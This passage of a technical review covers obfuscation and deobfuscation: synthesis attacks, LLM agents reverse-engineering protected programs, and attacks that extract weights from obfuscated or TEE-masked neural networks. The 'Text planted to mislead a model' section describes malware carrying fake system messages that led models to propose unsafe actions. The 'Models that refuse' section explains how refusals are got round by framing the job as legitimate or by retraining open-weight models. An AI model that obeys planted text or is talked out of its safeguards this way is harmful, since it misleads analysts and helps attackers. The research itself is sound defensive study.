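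Loki, the obfuscator that Schloegel and colleagues built, merges operations from the original program into longer formulas, which makes synthesis harder. It puts several of these formulas into each handler and uses a hidden key to select the right one. It also disguises the arithmetic by rewriting it 20 to 30 times, using replacements from a database of 843,467 expressions.

| Test | Tigress | Loki |
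|---|---|---|
| Instructions that input tracking could remove | 45% | 18% |
| Handlers that symbolic execution simplified | 31% | 18% |
| Formulas that synthesis recovered | 68% | 19% |
| Different arithmetic disguises in 7,000 handlers | 16 | 5,482 |

The 18 per cent of Loki's instructions that input tracking removed were unrelated to the protected calculation. The figure for symbolic execution applies to an attacker who has observed the hidden key by running the program. Without the key, symbolic execution simplified none of Loki's handlers. MBA-Blast, a forerunner of SiMBA, simplified only 157 of 55,000 expressions disguised by Loki, even though the experimenters had removed constants and other features that the tool couldn't process.

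If an attacker needs five particular formulas, and the chances are independent, synthesis recovers all five about one time in seven at Tigress's rate of 68 per cent and about one time in 4,000 at Loki's rate of 19 per cent. The experiments didn't include human attackers, however, who can fill in what the tool misses. Schloegel and colleagues acknowledge that human analysts are usually the ones who break obfuscation.

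The tests favoured the attackers in some ways, because the attackers were given the location and inputs of every handler and generally faced one defence at a time. But each attack had only an hour, and the team used Syntia for synthesis although it knew of a newer tool that performed better.

Loki makes the protected code 300 to 480 times slower, which is acceptable for a short routine that runs once. Protecting the function that VLC, a video player, uses to decrypt a DVD's keys raised its running time from 3 microseconds to 938, which nobody would notice. Code that does most of a program's work would become too slow.

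### Do the tools improve faster than the obfuscation?

Sebastian Schrittwieser and four colleagues asked in the title of a 2016 survey whether obfuscation can "keep pace with progress in code analysis". Such progress can mean new methods, the automation of old ones, or the free release of tools that only specialists once had, and these don't all advance at the same speed.

New methods arrive irregularly and can make a whole class of obfuscation nearly worthless. The algebra behind SiMBA comes from the same 2007 work that introduced the disguise, which used it to generate new expressions. According to Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler, the algebra's use for deobfuscation went unnoticed for a long time, possibly because the original theorem contained an error. Once researchers understood it, they could remove, in less than a millisecond, linear disguises that had resisted general-purpose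 tools.

Faster computers help only to a limited extent. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow, 2026) presents a synthesis tool for graphics processors, which can test huge numbers of formulas at once. It solved 90 per cent of a 2021 test set in under a second each. On a harder set, it found nearly all formulas up to length 11 within a minute and some of lengths 12 to 16, which neither of the two comparison tools could solve, but no tool solved a formula longer than 16.

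With five variables, there are 439 million candidate formulas of length 10 and 4.5 billion of length 11. A tool that runs ten times faster can therefore search formulas about one symbol longer in the same time, and a defender can cancel that gain by adding one symbol to the hidden formula. Most of Loki's formulas have lengths between 5 and 13, so Bathie and colleagues' new tool might recover many that Syntia missed. But they didn't test it on Loki, and it can't handle numerical constants or the bit shifts that Loki uses.

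Automation has moved more slowly. In 2015 the tracing tool already recovered most of the structure of programs protected by four commercial products. Yet *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) still describes virtualization as one of the most powerful protections and says that removing it takes considerable expertise and time. According to the paper, automation is hard because a tool that models one product's interpreter in detail depends too heavily on that product, while one built without assumptions about the product recovers too little to be useful. *ReSMT* (2025) also calls fully reliable automatic deobfuscation a remaining challenge. Language models may change this by making some of the judgements that analysts now make.

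Free tools spread quickly. The code for SiMBA and for *Syntia*, RUB-SysSec's synthesis tool, is public. This makes attacks easier for everyone, but it also lets defenders test a new obfuscation against the same tools before they ship it. The Loki team published its obfuscator along with the tools it had used to attack it.

Defenders also continue to produce new designs. *Hiding in the Particles* (2020) assembles the protected program from scattered fragments of existing code and adds encodings meant to resist general deobfuscation attacks. *XuanJia* (2026) presents a virtualization tool, and *Scrambler* (2026) presents a generator of mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions.

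All this supports the claim that deobfuscation tools keep improving, but not that they improve faster than obfuscation. Synthesis was well ahead of obfuscation in 2017, Loki closed much of the gap in 2022, and nobody has shown that the tools of 2026 have regained that lead. Without an accepted measure of obfuscation strength, nobody can directly compare the progress of the two sides.

### A shipped copy cannot improve

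The program under attack may be years old, so an attacker's tools don't need to outpace the newest obfuscation. A copy downloaded in 2010 has the same protection today, but attackers can use current tools on it. Better tools can therefore only raise the break rate for that copy. Linear mixed Boolean-arithmetic obfuscation from 2010 may have seemed strong at the time, but SiMBA can now remove it in a fraction of a second.

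Whether better tools lead to a break depends on how long the secret stays valuable. Suppose an attack costs $200,000 at release, its expected return is $50,000, and better tools halve the cost every two years. If the secret keeps its value, the attack breaks even after four years. If the value halves every year instead, the expected return after four years is about $3,000 against a cost of $50,000. The ratio of cost to return has then grown from 4 to 16 and keeps growing, so the attack never becomes profitable. Better tools are therefore a serious threat to a long-lived key or algorithm but a minor one to a game that earns most of its money in twelve weeks.

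Still, the owner can improve the next release, as Denuvo's makers did with some success for years. A new release can use an obfuscation designed against the latest tools and differ enough from the old one to make attackers' scripts useless. *Flexible Software Protection* (2020) takes this further by building protections partly out of the application's own code. The protection then varies between applications, so attackers can't learn it in advance, and they can't cleanly separate it from the code that does the program's real work.

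This answers the objection only for whatever is new in the release. If two versions contain the same secret, an attacker can take it from whichever is easier to break. A publisher that protects a new game each year avoids this problem, but an owner whose new release contains an old key or old model weights has to change those too, for instance by replacing the key or releasing a newly trained model that makes the old one less worth stealing.

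## What language models add to reverse engineering

SiMBA can simplify an expression in under a millisecond, but someone has to find the expression and recognise the type of obfuscation first, then judge whether the result makes sense. Language models can now do some of this work. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well they do it, and some also recorded the cost.

### How an agent works on a program

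Most analyses start with a decompiler, which turns machine code into C-like pseudocode. The pseudocode shows the program's loops and conditions, but not its original names or comments. A language model can read a page of pseudocode and suggest what the code does. An agent connects the model to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output is added to the model's input for the next command.

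Suppose an agent has to find a program's password. It might search the file for the message "wrong password", look up which function uses that message, and request the function's pseudocode. The pseudocode might show a loop that XORs each typed character with a constant and compares the results with a stored table. XORing the table with the same constant should then give the password, so the agent writes a short script to do this and enters the result. If the program rejects it, the agent revises its hypothesis, perhaps after running the program in a debugger. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repeated cycle of observing, comprehending and planning.

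An agent can also use the older deobfuscation tools. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave their agents a decompiler, a debugger, a symbolic execution tool and a solver, and let the model choose among them.

Agents read programs differently from people. Doria and colleagues recorded every step that strong agents and skilled humans took through the same program. Typically, 82 per cent of the agents' moves were jumps between functions that had no direct connection, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. Returns to code already seen made up 86 per cent of the humans' function views but only 8 per cent of the agents'. An agent has less need to go back because the code it has read stays in its context window, the text a model can process at one time.

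### Rewriting obfuscated code

The experiment that focuses most directly on obfuscation gave the models no tools. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) presents BinDeobfBench, a benchmark built from 2,092 short C and C++ programs. It uses six obfuscations, including flattening, opaque predicates and mixed Boolean-arithmetic, but not virtualization. Applied alone and in every combination, they give 63 versions of each program. Compiling these for four processor types with four compiler settings brings the total to 2,108,736 obfuscated programs. The researchers sampled 500 functions for each configuration. Each of nine models received the pseudocode of an obfuscated function and had to write a clean version.

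At the heaviest level, which combined all six obfuscations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89 per cent for preserving the program's meaning. ChatDEOB, a smaller model that the researchers trained specifically for deobfuscation, scored 58.30 per cent.

Nobody can run pseudocode to check it, so DeepSeek-R1's score of 63 per cent measures how similar the rewritten function is to the original, not how much of the meaning the model recovered. A neural network's comparison of the two texts contributes 55 per cent of the score, and the rest comes from the overlap between features such as function calls and return values. Code with a single obfuscation applied already scored between 61 and 86 per cent before any model had changed it. Against opaque predicates, DeepSeek-R1's rewriting lowered the score from 70 to 63 per cent.

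The models did much better at making code easier to read. On a standard measure of the effort needed to read a program, mixed Boolean-arithmetic obfuscation raised the average from 77,500 to 498,300, and DeepSeek-R1 reduced it to 102,600. But readable code can still be wrong, and it may then mislead an analyst more than code that is obviously unfinished.

Traditional tools were still better at the tasks they specialise in. D810, a rule-based deobfuscator, raised the textual match between flattened functions and their originals from 27 to 83 per cent, while the best language model reached 49 per cent. But the traditional tools in the comparison couldn't process combined obfuscations, which the models could at least attempt.

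The models in this benchmark are far behind those of late 2026. They include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, and the newest are from about mid-2025. The scores therefore don't show what a current model could do, especially one that can run tools and test its own answers.

Promon's *App Threat Report Q1 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten more models on thousands of code samples that the researchers had protected with Obfuscator-LLVM, a widely used free tool that flattens control flow and disguises instructions. Promon reports "both reassurance and warnings". It sells obfuscation, so it benefits if customers conclude that free protection has become risky and that better protection still works.

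### Agents against skilled humans

Doria and colleagues compared nine models with people who had analysed the same two programs in an earlier study. One program, RPC, was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other, Secrets, was an encrypted file manager. They graded each analysis on seven points, such as whether it explained how the program generated a password. Every model analysed each program five times. The best human group was the ten people, out of 48, who had understood each program fastest.

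| Average score out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Bottom ten humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The statistical test ruled out a true score more than one point below that of the best humans for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on either program. The models needed about 11 minutes per program, while the best humans averaged 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets.

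Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, but running it takes expensive hardware. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model, runs on a single graphics processor. It scored only 3.2 on RPC when it had to operate the tools itself, but 6.8 with one decompiler and 7.0 with another when it received the whole decompiled program at once. Small models may therefore score poorly partly because they have trouble choosing and using tools, a problem that better software could reduce. On Secrets, though, the same change didn't bring Gemma to the level of the best humans.

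The comparison was limited to static analysis of two small programs, because neither the agents nor the humans could run them. The programs' source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have been trained on it. The programs used encryption and unusual encodings, but Doria and colleagues mention no obfuscation. Their results show that agents can read ordinary compiled code very well, but not that they can remove a protection.

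Participants in the earlier human study could also work with a language model. Novices who did so understood programs almost twice as fast as novices who worked alone, and matched the experts' speed. The experts gained little. On programs of this kind, a model can apparently make up for much of a novice's lack of experience.

### What a solved task costs

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering tasks from security contests. In each task, the agent had to recover a hidden string, called a flag, from a program. With the standard prompt, the models solved 45 to 62 per cent of the tasks and cost $0.86 to $2.87 per solved task. At the $100 an hour assumed in earlier examples, $2.87 pays for less than two minutes of an expert's time. The models reached 70 per cent of their successes within two minutes.

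Solutions to such tasks often appear online, so Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised them. They gave each model the task descriptions without the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 tasks in the easier collection, but no model did so for any of the 61 harder ones. They then renamed harder tasks that a model had already solved. Opus 4.7 failed about 8 per cent of them on the second run, and GPT-5 failed 30 per cent. Chance may explain some of these failures, because each model had only one attempt at each version.

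David and Gervais avoided the problem of published solutions by generating 12 new tasks from templates. They allowed five minutes and three answers per task. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. GPT-5.5 failed one of the six harder tasks and solved all six easier ones, which included a program that checked for a debugger and one that ran its password check in a tiny virtual machine.

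But each generated program had only 17 to 54 lines of source code. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on eight programs that hobbyists had written as puzzles for one another, and it solved only three. The five-minute limit may have made a considerable difference, since human solvers can spend hours or days on such puzzles.

### Where agents get stuck

The results of Benkraouda and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts to break a protection will often fail, even if they are cheap enough to make in large numbers. When agents failed, the researchers gave them a larger budget, more rounds or instructions not to give up. These changes turned only 10 to 15 per cent of the failures into successes.

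When the agents failed, it was usually because they hadn't understood the program. On the harder tasks, they were as likely to work out how the program branched in failed runs as in successful ones. But they identified its central algorithm in 76 per cent of successful runs and only 46 per cent of failed ones. In failed runs they tended to repeat commands and reread the same code, while in successful runs they went on to write a script that computed the answer. As with the earlier team that didn't know whether its methods could work, each failure makes another attempt of the same kind less likely to succeed.

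Nishizaka and colleagues looked more closely at how protections cause these failures. They gave three agents 24 tasks from 2025 contests, with up to three attempts at each. Claude Code solved 15 tasks, Codex CLI solved 14 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19. Two human evaluators studied the records of the failed attempts and found four recurring weaknesses. The agents assumed that unfamiliar code followed patterns common in their training data, accepted the output of tools without checking it, lost track of earlier findings in long runs, and stuck to plans that weren't working.

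Several common defences didn't stop the agents for long. When a program decrypted its code only at run time, they copied the decrypted code from memory. When a program shut down on detecting a debugger, they removed the check. Codex solved one task in 11 minutes and Claude Code solved it in 13, although only 0.7 per cent of contestants had solved it during the original contest.

Combined defences worked better. Several tasks both hid their code or behaviour and complicated the underlying logic, for example by heavily restructuring the control flow. Claude Code and Codex failed four of these tasks both with and without a decompiler. ChatGPT solved two of the four, one of them only after more than four hours. In one of the remaining two, no agent found a workable way to debug the program, but no human contestant had solved that task either, so the failure is little evidence of a weakness specific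 to agents.

False clues worked because the agents tended to trust what they had found. One program used a known cipher but included constants associated with other ciphers, and in several runs the agents identified the wrong one. In another, the decompiler's output suggested that the program called a decoy function, and agents solved a password check that never ran. This second task also combined concealment with complicated logic, but Claude Code solved it in 11 minutes once the researchers removed the decompiler. Across all tasks, Claude Code solved 17 without a decompiler and 15 with one, while Codex solved 14 in both cases. Obfuscation that only makes decompilers fail may therefore offer little protection against agents that can read machine instructions directly.

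### Text planted to mislead a model

Some programmers now put messages to language models in their programs. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a piece of Mac malware that contained 3.5 kilobytes of fake "system" messages meant to steer a model away from analysing it. This text only has to appear among the strings that an analysis tool passes to the model, so the processor never needs to run it.

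Santos-Grueiro tested the method on two models with 20 small programs, for a total of 40 cases. The programs contained text meant to make the model propose an unsafe action. The models did so in 35 cases, and never with clean versions of the same programs. When the analysis software marked everything from the program as data, the number fell to 15. A separate check outside the model then blocked all 15 proposals and still allowed all 40 of the analyst's legitimate requests.

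Planted text can also create false evidence even if it contains no instructions. Suppose a program contains the unused string "credential dump enabled". A string search finds it, the decompiler shows it again, and a third tool copies it into its summary. A model may then count three pieces of evidence for a feature that doesn't exist. When the software accepted claims based on the number of supporting records, it confirmed a false claim in 23 of 40 cases. When it counted records with the same origin as one, it confirmed no false claims and kept all 40 well-supported claims.

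This defence will probably weaken as analysts adopt such controls. Filters that search for suspicious wording are weak controls, and researchers have already bypassed two kinds. The more effective controls don't need to recognise the planted text, so rewording it doesn't help the defender. So far the evidence for them comes from synthetic programs and tightly limited workflows. Agents that choose their own tools and work for hours may be harder to control.

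The effect of false clues also depends on the attacker's goal. A malware analyst may want only a written report, and a false statement in it can go unnoticed. Someone trying to get past a licence check can run the program to see whether the crack worked, so false clues waste time but can't easily make a failed crack look successful.

### Filling the context window

Obfuscation usually makes programs longer, so it might leave an agent with more code than it can process at once. Doria and colleagues tested this limit by decompiling 4,000 real programs. They found that 1.9 per cent of Linux system programs and 39.1 per cent of Windows applications were too long for even a million-token context window. Disassembled code, which lists individual machine instructions, was roughly twice as long as decompiled code.

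In the student experiments described earlier, opaque predicates roughly tripled the length of a car-racing game. With the same growth, a program that filled 40 per cent of a language model's context window would need 120 per cent. This can protect the program without slowing it much if the added code rarely runs.

But an agent doesn't have to load the whole program. It can request a few functions at a time, save notes in a file and use an older tool to remove junk before reading. In Doria and colleagues' tests, the strongest agents never used more than about 6 per cent of their context window on the two small programs. Larger windows would also let agents read more at once of programs that are already on sale. Filling the window is therefore likely to cause delays and errors, but it is a poor basis for protection that has to last for years.

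### Models that refuse

A model may also decline to help someone break a protection. The experiments give little evidence of how often this happens, because they used programs made for contests or training. David and Gervais excluded commercial software and told the models that the task was educational. Their success rates might have been lower if the prompt had asked the agent to crack a product.

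A model's refusals can stop some casual attackers, but the company that provides the model sets the rules, not the software's owner. That company has to let malware analysts and security testers do nearly the same work as software pirates, so an attacker can describe the job as legitimate. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less often, and one such model, Kimi K3, has already matched the best humans on unprotected programs. Refusals are the least dependable of the three defences against a dedicated attacker.

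### How far the price of skill has fallen

Early in 2026, a customer told Quarkslab that language models had made obfuscation obsolete. The customer had a record of a model recovering the hidden strings from one of the customer's protected libraries. Quarkslab called this view "not right, but not entirely wrong", and the experiments support a similar conclusion.

Language models have made it much easier to read small, ordinary programs and to remove simple protections, such as encoded strings, code that decrypts itself at run time, basic debugger checks and very small virtual machines. The evidence for flattening and mixed Boolean-arithmetic is weaker, since the largest test used old models without tools and measured similarity instead of correct behaviour. A similar gain against commercial virtualization remains unproven. These experiments include no reported tests on VMProtect or Themida,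 and success against a virtual machine in a 39-line puzzle doesn't show that a model could defeat either product.

This changes which attacks on simple protections are worth the money. The customer in the earlier example wanted to avoid a $60 licence fee. If an agent can make an attempt for $3, the attempt is worthwhile when it has more than a 5 per cent chance of success, leaving aside legal risk and the customer's own time. Obfuscation that never gave experts much difficulty but used to deter casual attackers may no longer deter them.

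With stronger protections, the saving depends on how much of the work still needs a person. Elastic, a security company, points out that obfuscation works partly because applying it takes much less time than undoing it, and that language models have changed this balance. The attack in the earlier example takes 2,000 hours and costs $200,000. If agents can do half of the work for almost nothing, the cost falls to about $100,000, and if they can do 90 per cent, it falls to about $20,000. But the cost hardly changes if an expert still has to spend most of the 2,000 hours deobfuscating the code and agents can speed up only the reading that follows.

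Cheap agents also let more people try, but their chances of success aren't independent. A thousand people who use the same model with similar tools will often fail at the same point, like the five teams with shared methods in the earlier example. When a stronger model appears, all of them can try again for a few dollars each. A newer model isn't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 percentage points more of Benkraouda and colleagues' tasks than Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 solved 6 points fewer than GPT-5. Only one new model has to succeed, though, so the break rate for an old program may stay low for months and then jump when a better model is released.

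## Obfuscated neural networks under attack

AI agents help an attacker most with unfamiliar code, and a neural network contains very little of it. The network repeats a few standard operations, and most of its value lies in the weights. An owner who obfuscates a model is therefore mainly trying to hide the weights from someone whose processor must multiply by them to run it.

### Why a model is hard to hide

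An ordinary app may contain thousands of functions that exist nowhere else, whereas an image model may have a hundred layers that mostly perform standard operations. These are convolutions (which slide a small grid of weights across the picture), matrix multiplications or simple steps such as setting negative values to zero. Textbooks describe these operations, and renaming a convolution does not change what it computes.

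The runtime, the software that loads a model and carries out its operations, is often public. TensorFlow Lite, a widely used runtime for phones, is open source. An attacker can read how it loads weights and decide where to record them, whereas someone attacking a commercial virtualization tool first has to learn a private instruction set. Encrypting the model file doesn't help for long, because an attacker can normally use dynamic analysis to copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs.

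Attackers can also tolerate errors in the weights they recover, because a model with slightly wrong weights usually gives nearly the same answers, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. Developers rely on the same tolerance when they round a model's weights to fit it onto a device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists this rounding among the usual steps.

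### ModelObfuscator and the tool that undid it

Mingyi Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that obfuscates TensorFlow Lite models in five ways. It renames operations, so `Conv2D`, a convolution, might become `Tozwyu`. It moves the weights out of the model file and stores them with the runtime's code. It also gives false information about the network's structure, adds connections that carry no data, and inserts extra layers that do not change the output. The tool then rebuilds the runtime to recognise the new names.

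This obfuscation worked against the tools of the time, which read model files without running them. It also slowed the models only slightly. On a phone, processing 1,000 inputs took an average of 74.3 seconds instead of 73.9.

In *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), six of the seven researchers attacked their own tool with DLModelExplorer, which observes the model while it runs. The runtime has to use an operation's name to find the matching code, so an attacker can use the name `Tozwyu` to find that code too. There, DLModelExplorer attaches a recorder to the function that prepares the weights for use. All the weights pass through this function, so the recorder captures them wherever the obfuscator stored them.

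DLModelExplorer finds the false layers by replacing each operation in turn with one that copies its input. If the model's output stays the same, the operation was a decoy. The tool then identifies the real operations. Those with weights are of only a few kinds, which it can tell apart by the size of the output they produce from the same input. For the rest, it runs a list of known operations on the recorded inputs until one produces the recorded output.

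The researchers tested DLModelExplorer on ten models. A fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier came from Android apps, and the other eight were public models: MobileNet, MNASNet, SqueezeNet, EfficientNet, MiDaS, LeNet, PoseNet and SSD. On average, the tool extracted 98.76 per cent of the weights, counting only those with an error below 0.0001. It recovered every weight in six models and at least 95 per cent in the others. The whole attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

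The attackers had built the obfuscator, so they knew it unusually well. But they used only public source code and control of the device, which any host attacker has.

### Weights that never return to their original values

DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, tries to make the recorded weights wrong. It multiplies a layer's weights by a secret factor and builds the matching division into the weights of a later layer. Dividing the layer's result in a separate step would be simpler, but an attacker would notice the extra division and could record the factor.

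Suppose two successive layers have one weight each, 3 and 4. An input *x* becomes 3*x* and then 12*x*. If the obfuscator doubles the first weight and halves the second, the weights become 6 and 2, and the input becomes 6*x* and then 12*x* as before. The program never restores the 3 or the 4, so recording it as it runs reveals only 6 and 2.

Layers usually also add a constant. If the first adds 1 and the second adds 5, the original result is 4(3*x* + 1) + 5, or 12*x* + 9. The obfuscator has to double the first constant along with the first weight, but it doesn't change the second constant. This gives 2(6*x* + 2) + 5, which is also 12*x* + 9.

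Many phone models make this harder by following a layer with a step that turns negative values into 0 and caps the rest at 6. Doubling would then cause errors: a value of 4 would become 8, the cap would cut it to 6, and halving would give 3 instead of 4. DynaMO therefore uses factors between 0 and 1, and adds a layer that reverses the factor and applies the cap again. With a factor of one half, a value of 10 becomes 5, which is below the cap. The added layer doubles it to 10 and caps it at 6, the same result as in the original model.

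This also makes the decoys part of the model's computation. If a decoy carries part of a factor, replacing it with a copying step changes the model's answer, so DLModelExplorer misclassifies it as a real layer.

| Average result of DLModelExplorer on ten models | Against ModelObfuscator | Against DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights extracted correctly | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Operations correctly classed as real or decoy | 99.89% | 60.04% |
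| Operations correctly named | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Similarity of recovered structure (1 = identical) | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The 60 per cent in the second row overstates the attack's success, because DLModelExplorer labelled nearly everything as real and recognised only 0.5 per cent of the decoys. DynaMO added little delay but raised the average model's memory use from 58.4 to 74.8 megabytes. ModelObfuscator's disguises, which DynaMO includes, accounted for most of this increase.

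But these figures come from an attack that DynaMO was built to stop, and that attack did not look for the factors. Each factor multiplies all the weights in a layer, so weights of 3, −1 and 5 might become 6, −2 and 10, which leaves their ratios unchanged. Someone with a similar public model could compare the ratios and estimate the factor.

An attacker who only wants to run the model may not need the factors. The weights 6 and 2 turn *x* into 12*x* on any machine, so the disguised weights still work, and the attacker can take the obfuscated file together with its rebuilt runtime. DynaMO hides the original scale of the weights and makes the design harder to read, which may frustrate a competitor who wants to study or convert the model, but it doesn't tie the model to the owner's app.

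### Models in compiled form

Another approach is to ship no recognisable model file. CustomDLCoder, also by Mingyi Zhou and colleagues, turns a model into C and C++ code that a compiler builds into the app, so tools that search apps for model files find nothing.

An attacker who has only the compiled program must recover the model from machine code. One earlier tool, REDLC, did this for programs built with TVM, a compiler for neural networks. It analyzed the disassembled code, identified the operations and produced a model that could be retrained. Such tools can fail on code from a different compiler.

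Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroScope*, reduced this dependence by running the compiled model and using machine learning to interpret what they observed. Their method works across several compilers and types of hardware because it doesn't look for patterns specific to one compiler. They also applied it to a proprietary model built with a closed-source compiler, and learned enough to construct inputs that make the model produce wrong outputs. This kind of attack can succeed with partial knowledge of the model, so it doesn't show that they obtained a complete copy.

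Phone formats also leave out what a model needs for training, including the ability to calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly. Attackers use gradients to design misleading inputs and need them to retrain a stolen model. Huang and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converts the phone model through ONNX, a common exchange format, into a version that supports gradients. Leaving out gradient support doesn't hide anything secret, since attackers can add it back with public software.

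### Keeping a small secret in trusted hardware

DynaMO's disguised weights work without a secret. An owner can prevent this by keeping part of the calculation in a trusted execution environment, so that the weights outside it are useless alone. Keeping the whole model inside would be safer, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes this as impractical for leading language models because of memory and speed limits. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) put the average slowdown from shielding the whole model at 112 times, compared with 1.49 times for their own scheme, which disguises the weights and leaves the heavy computation to an ordinary processor.

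In such schemes, the trusted environment disguises the weights and sends them to the graphics processor, which multiplies the input by them. The trusted environment then corrects the result. This saves time only if the correction takes much less work than the multiplication.

NNSplitter changes 0.002 per cent of a model's weights and keeps the correct values in trusted hardware. According to Huang and colleagues, this lowers the exposed model's accuracy to 10 per cent. GroupCover disguises the convolution kernels of image models by clustering them and covering them with one another. Other schemes shuffle the columns of each weight matrix and multiply them by secret numbers.

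In 2025 Wang, Dong and colleagues showed in *Game of Arrows* why shuffling and scaling fail for many models. Companies often fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on private data. This usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose a column is (3.1, 3.9) in the public model and (3, 4) in the private one. Doubling the private column to disguise it gives (6, 8). Drawn as an arrow, the disguised column is longer, but it points the same way as the private one and almost the same way as the public one.

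The ArrowMatch attack undoes the shuffle by comparing the directions of weight vectors. It then queries the protected model to get a small set of labelled examples and uses them to fit the vectors' lengths. The attack worked on five widely used defences.

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a replacement. It disguises each column *w* as

*w′* = *pw* + *qv*

before shuffling. The numbers *p* and *q* are secret and differ between columns, while *v* is a secret arrow shared by all of them. Adding a multiple of *v* turns each arrow in a new direction. The trusted environment can correct the result cheaply, because it has to multiply the input by only one extra column, *v*. Wang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak cut the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model. ArrowMatch did little better against it than an attacker who sees only the model's outputs.

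### How ArrowCloak fell

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio, which exploits the shared arrow, *v*. Suppose that *v* points along the first of three coordinates, and that two private columns are (3, 4, 2) and (1, −2, 5). ArrowCloak might double the first column and add 50 to its first coordinate, which gives (56, 8, 4), and triple the second column and subtract 40 from its first coordinate, which gives (−37, −6, 15).

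The large differences in the first coordinate reveal the mask. If the attacker ignores that coordinate, the columns become (8, 4) and (−6, 15), which are exact multiples of (4, 2) and (−2, 5). The attacker can again match them with the public model by direction. In a real model, *v* can point in any direction, but singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the direction in which the columns vary most.

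The attacker then uses the public weights to estimate *p* and the size of the mask. If the public version of the first column is (3.1, 4.1, 1.9), the best fit for *p* is 1.98, and the recovered column is about (3.1, 4.04, 2.02). The attacker recovers only the public value along the direction of *v*. The recovered column keeps the effects of private training in every other direction, and a real model has hundreds of these.

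Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task and matched between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the columns. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to more than 99 per cent of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The attack needed no queries to the protected model and no training data, but it needed the exact public model the owner had started from.

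ArrowCloak's designers based their mathematical argument for its security on learning with errors, a problem cryptographers consider hard. It involves solving linear equations whose results contain small random errors. To show that ArrowCloak is equally hard to break, the designers would have had to prove that anyone who could break it could also solve this problem. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's own equation in a similar form. This doesn't prove that ArrowCloak is secure, because easy problems can be written that way too. ArrowCloak's "errors" also depend on the rest of its equation, whereas learning with errors requires them to be independent.

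Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this flaw alone didn't make ArrowCloak breakable. Still, the episode shows that a security argument is worth little until other experts have checked it.

A natural repair is to use more than one mask arrow. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, a language model whose smaller weight matrices are 768 by 768. With 64 arrows, the stolen copy still agreed with the original on 95.53 per cent of inputs. With 512, the attack matched almost every column, but agreement fell to 48.05 per cent, no better than random guessing on the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

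Liu and colleagues stress that even 512 arrows don't remove the leak. Against an attacker who wants a working model, though, the defence had succeeded. Its weakness is the computation it requires. Multiplying one input by a 768-by-768 matrix takes 589,824 multiplications. Correcting for a mask with 512 arrows takes 2 × 768 × 512, or 786,432, so for matrices of this size the trusted environment would do more work than if it had done the original calculation itself.

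### Why cheap masks share a weakness

Hanyi Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) generalised this problem in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They examined seven schemes and found that each uses one or more of the same four operations: shuffling columns, scaling columns, changing a few individual weights and adding a mask built from a few arrows. Six of the schemes rely on a single operation, while ArrowCloak combines three. However often a designer stacks these operations, the result has the form

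(*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

where *W* is the original weight matrix, *S* contains the few individual changes, *L* is the mask, *D* scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Extra layers of the same disguises therefore add no new kind of protection.

A completely random mask would hide *W* well. But to remove its effect, the trusted environment would have to multiply the input by the whole mask, which takes as much work as the original multiplication. A mask built from two vectors needs only 3,072 multiplications for a 768-by-768 matrix, but the structure that reduces the work also gives an attacker a pattern to look for.

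The Collapse attack also exploits a common precaution. Many schemes regularly change their masks and shuffles so that an attacker can't collect observations under a single key. But *W* stays the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of it. Collapse uses four copies. It first matches their columns by testing how many independent directions different groups of columns contain, then compares the copies to isolate and subtract the masks.

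In its last stage, Collapse restores the column order by comparison with the public model and fine-tunes the result on data amounting to at most 1 per cent of the original training set. Hanyi Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. They report that Collapse extracts high-fidelity copies of models protected by earlier defences, and name ArrowCloak, LoRO and TSQP among the schemes that share the weakness.

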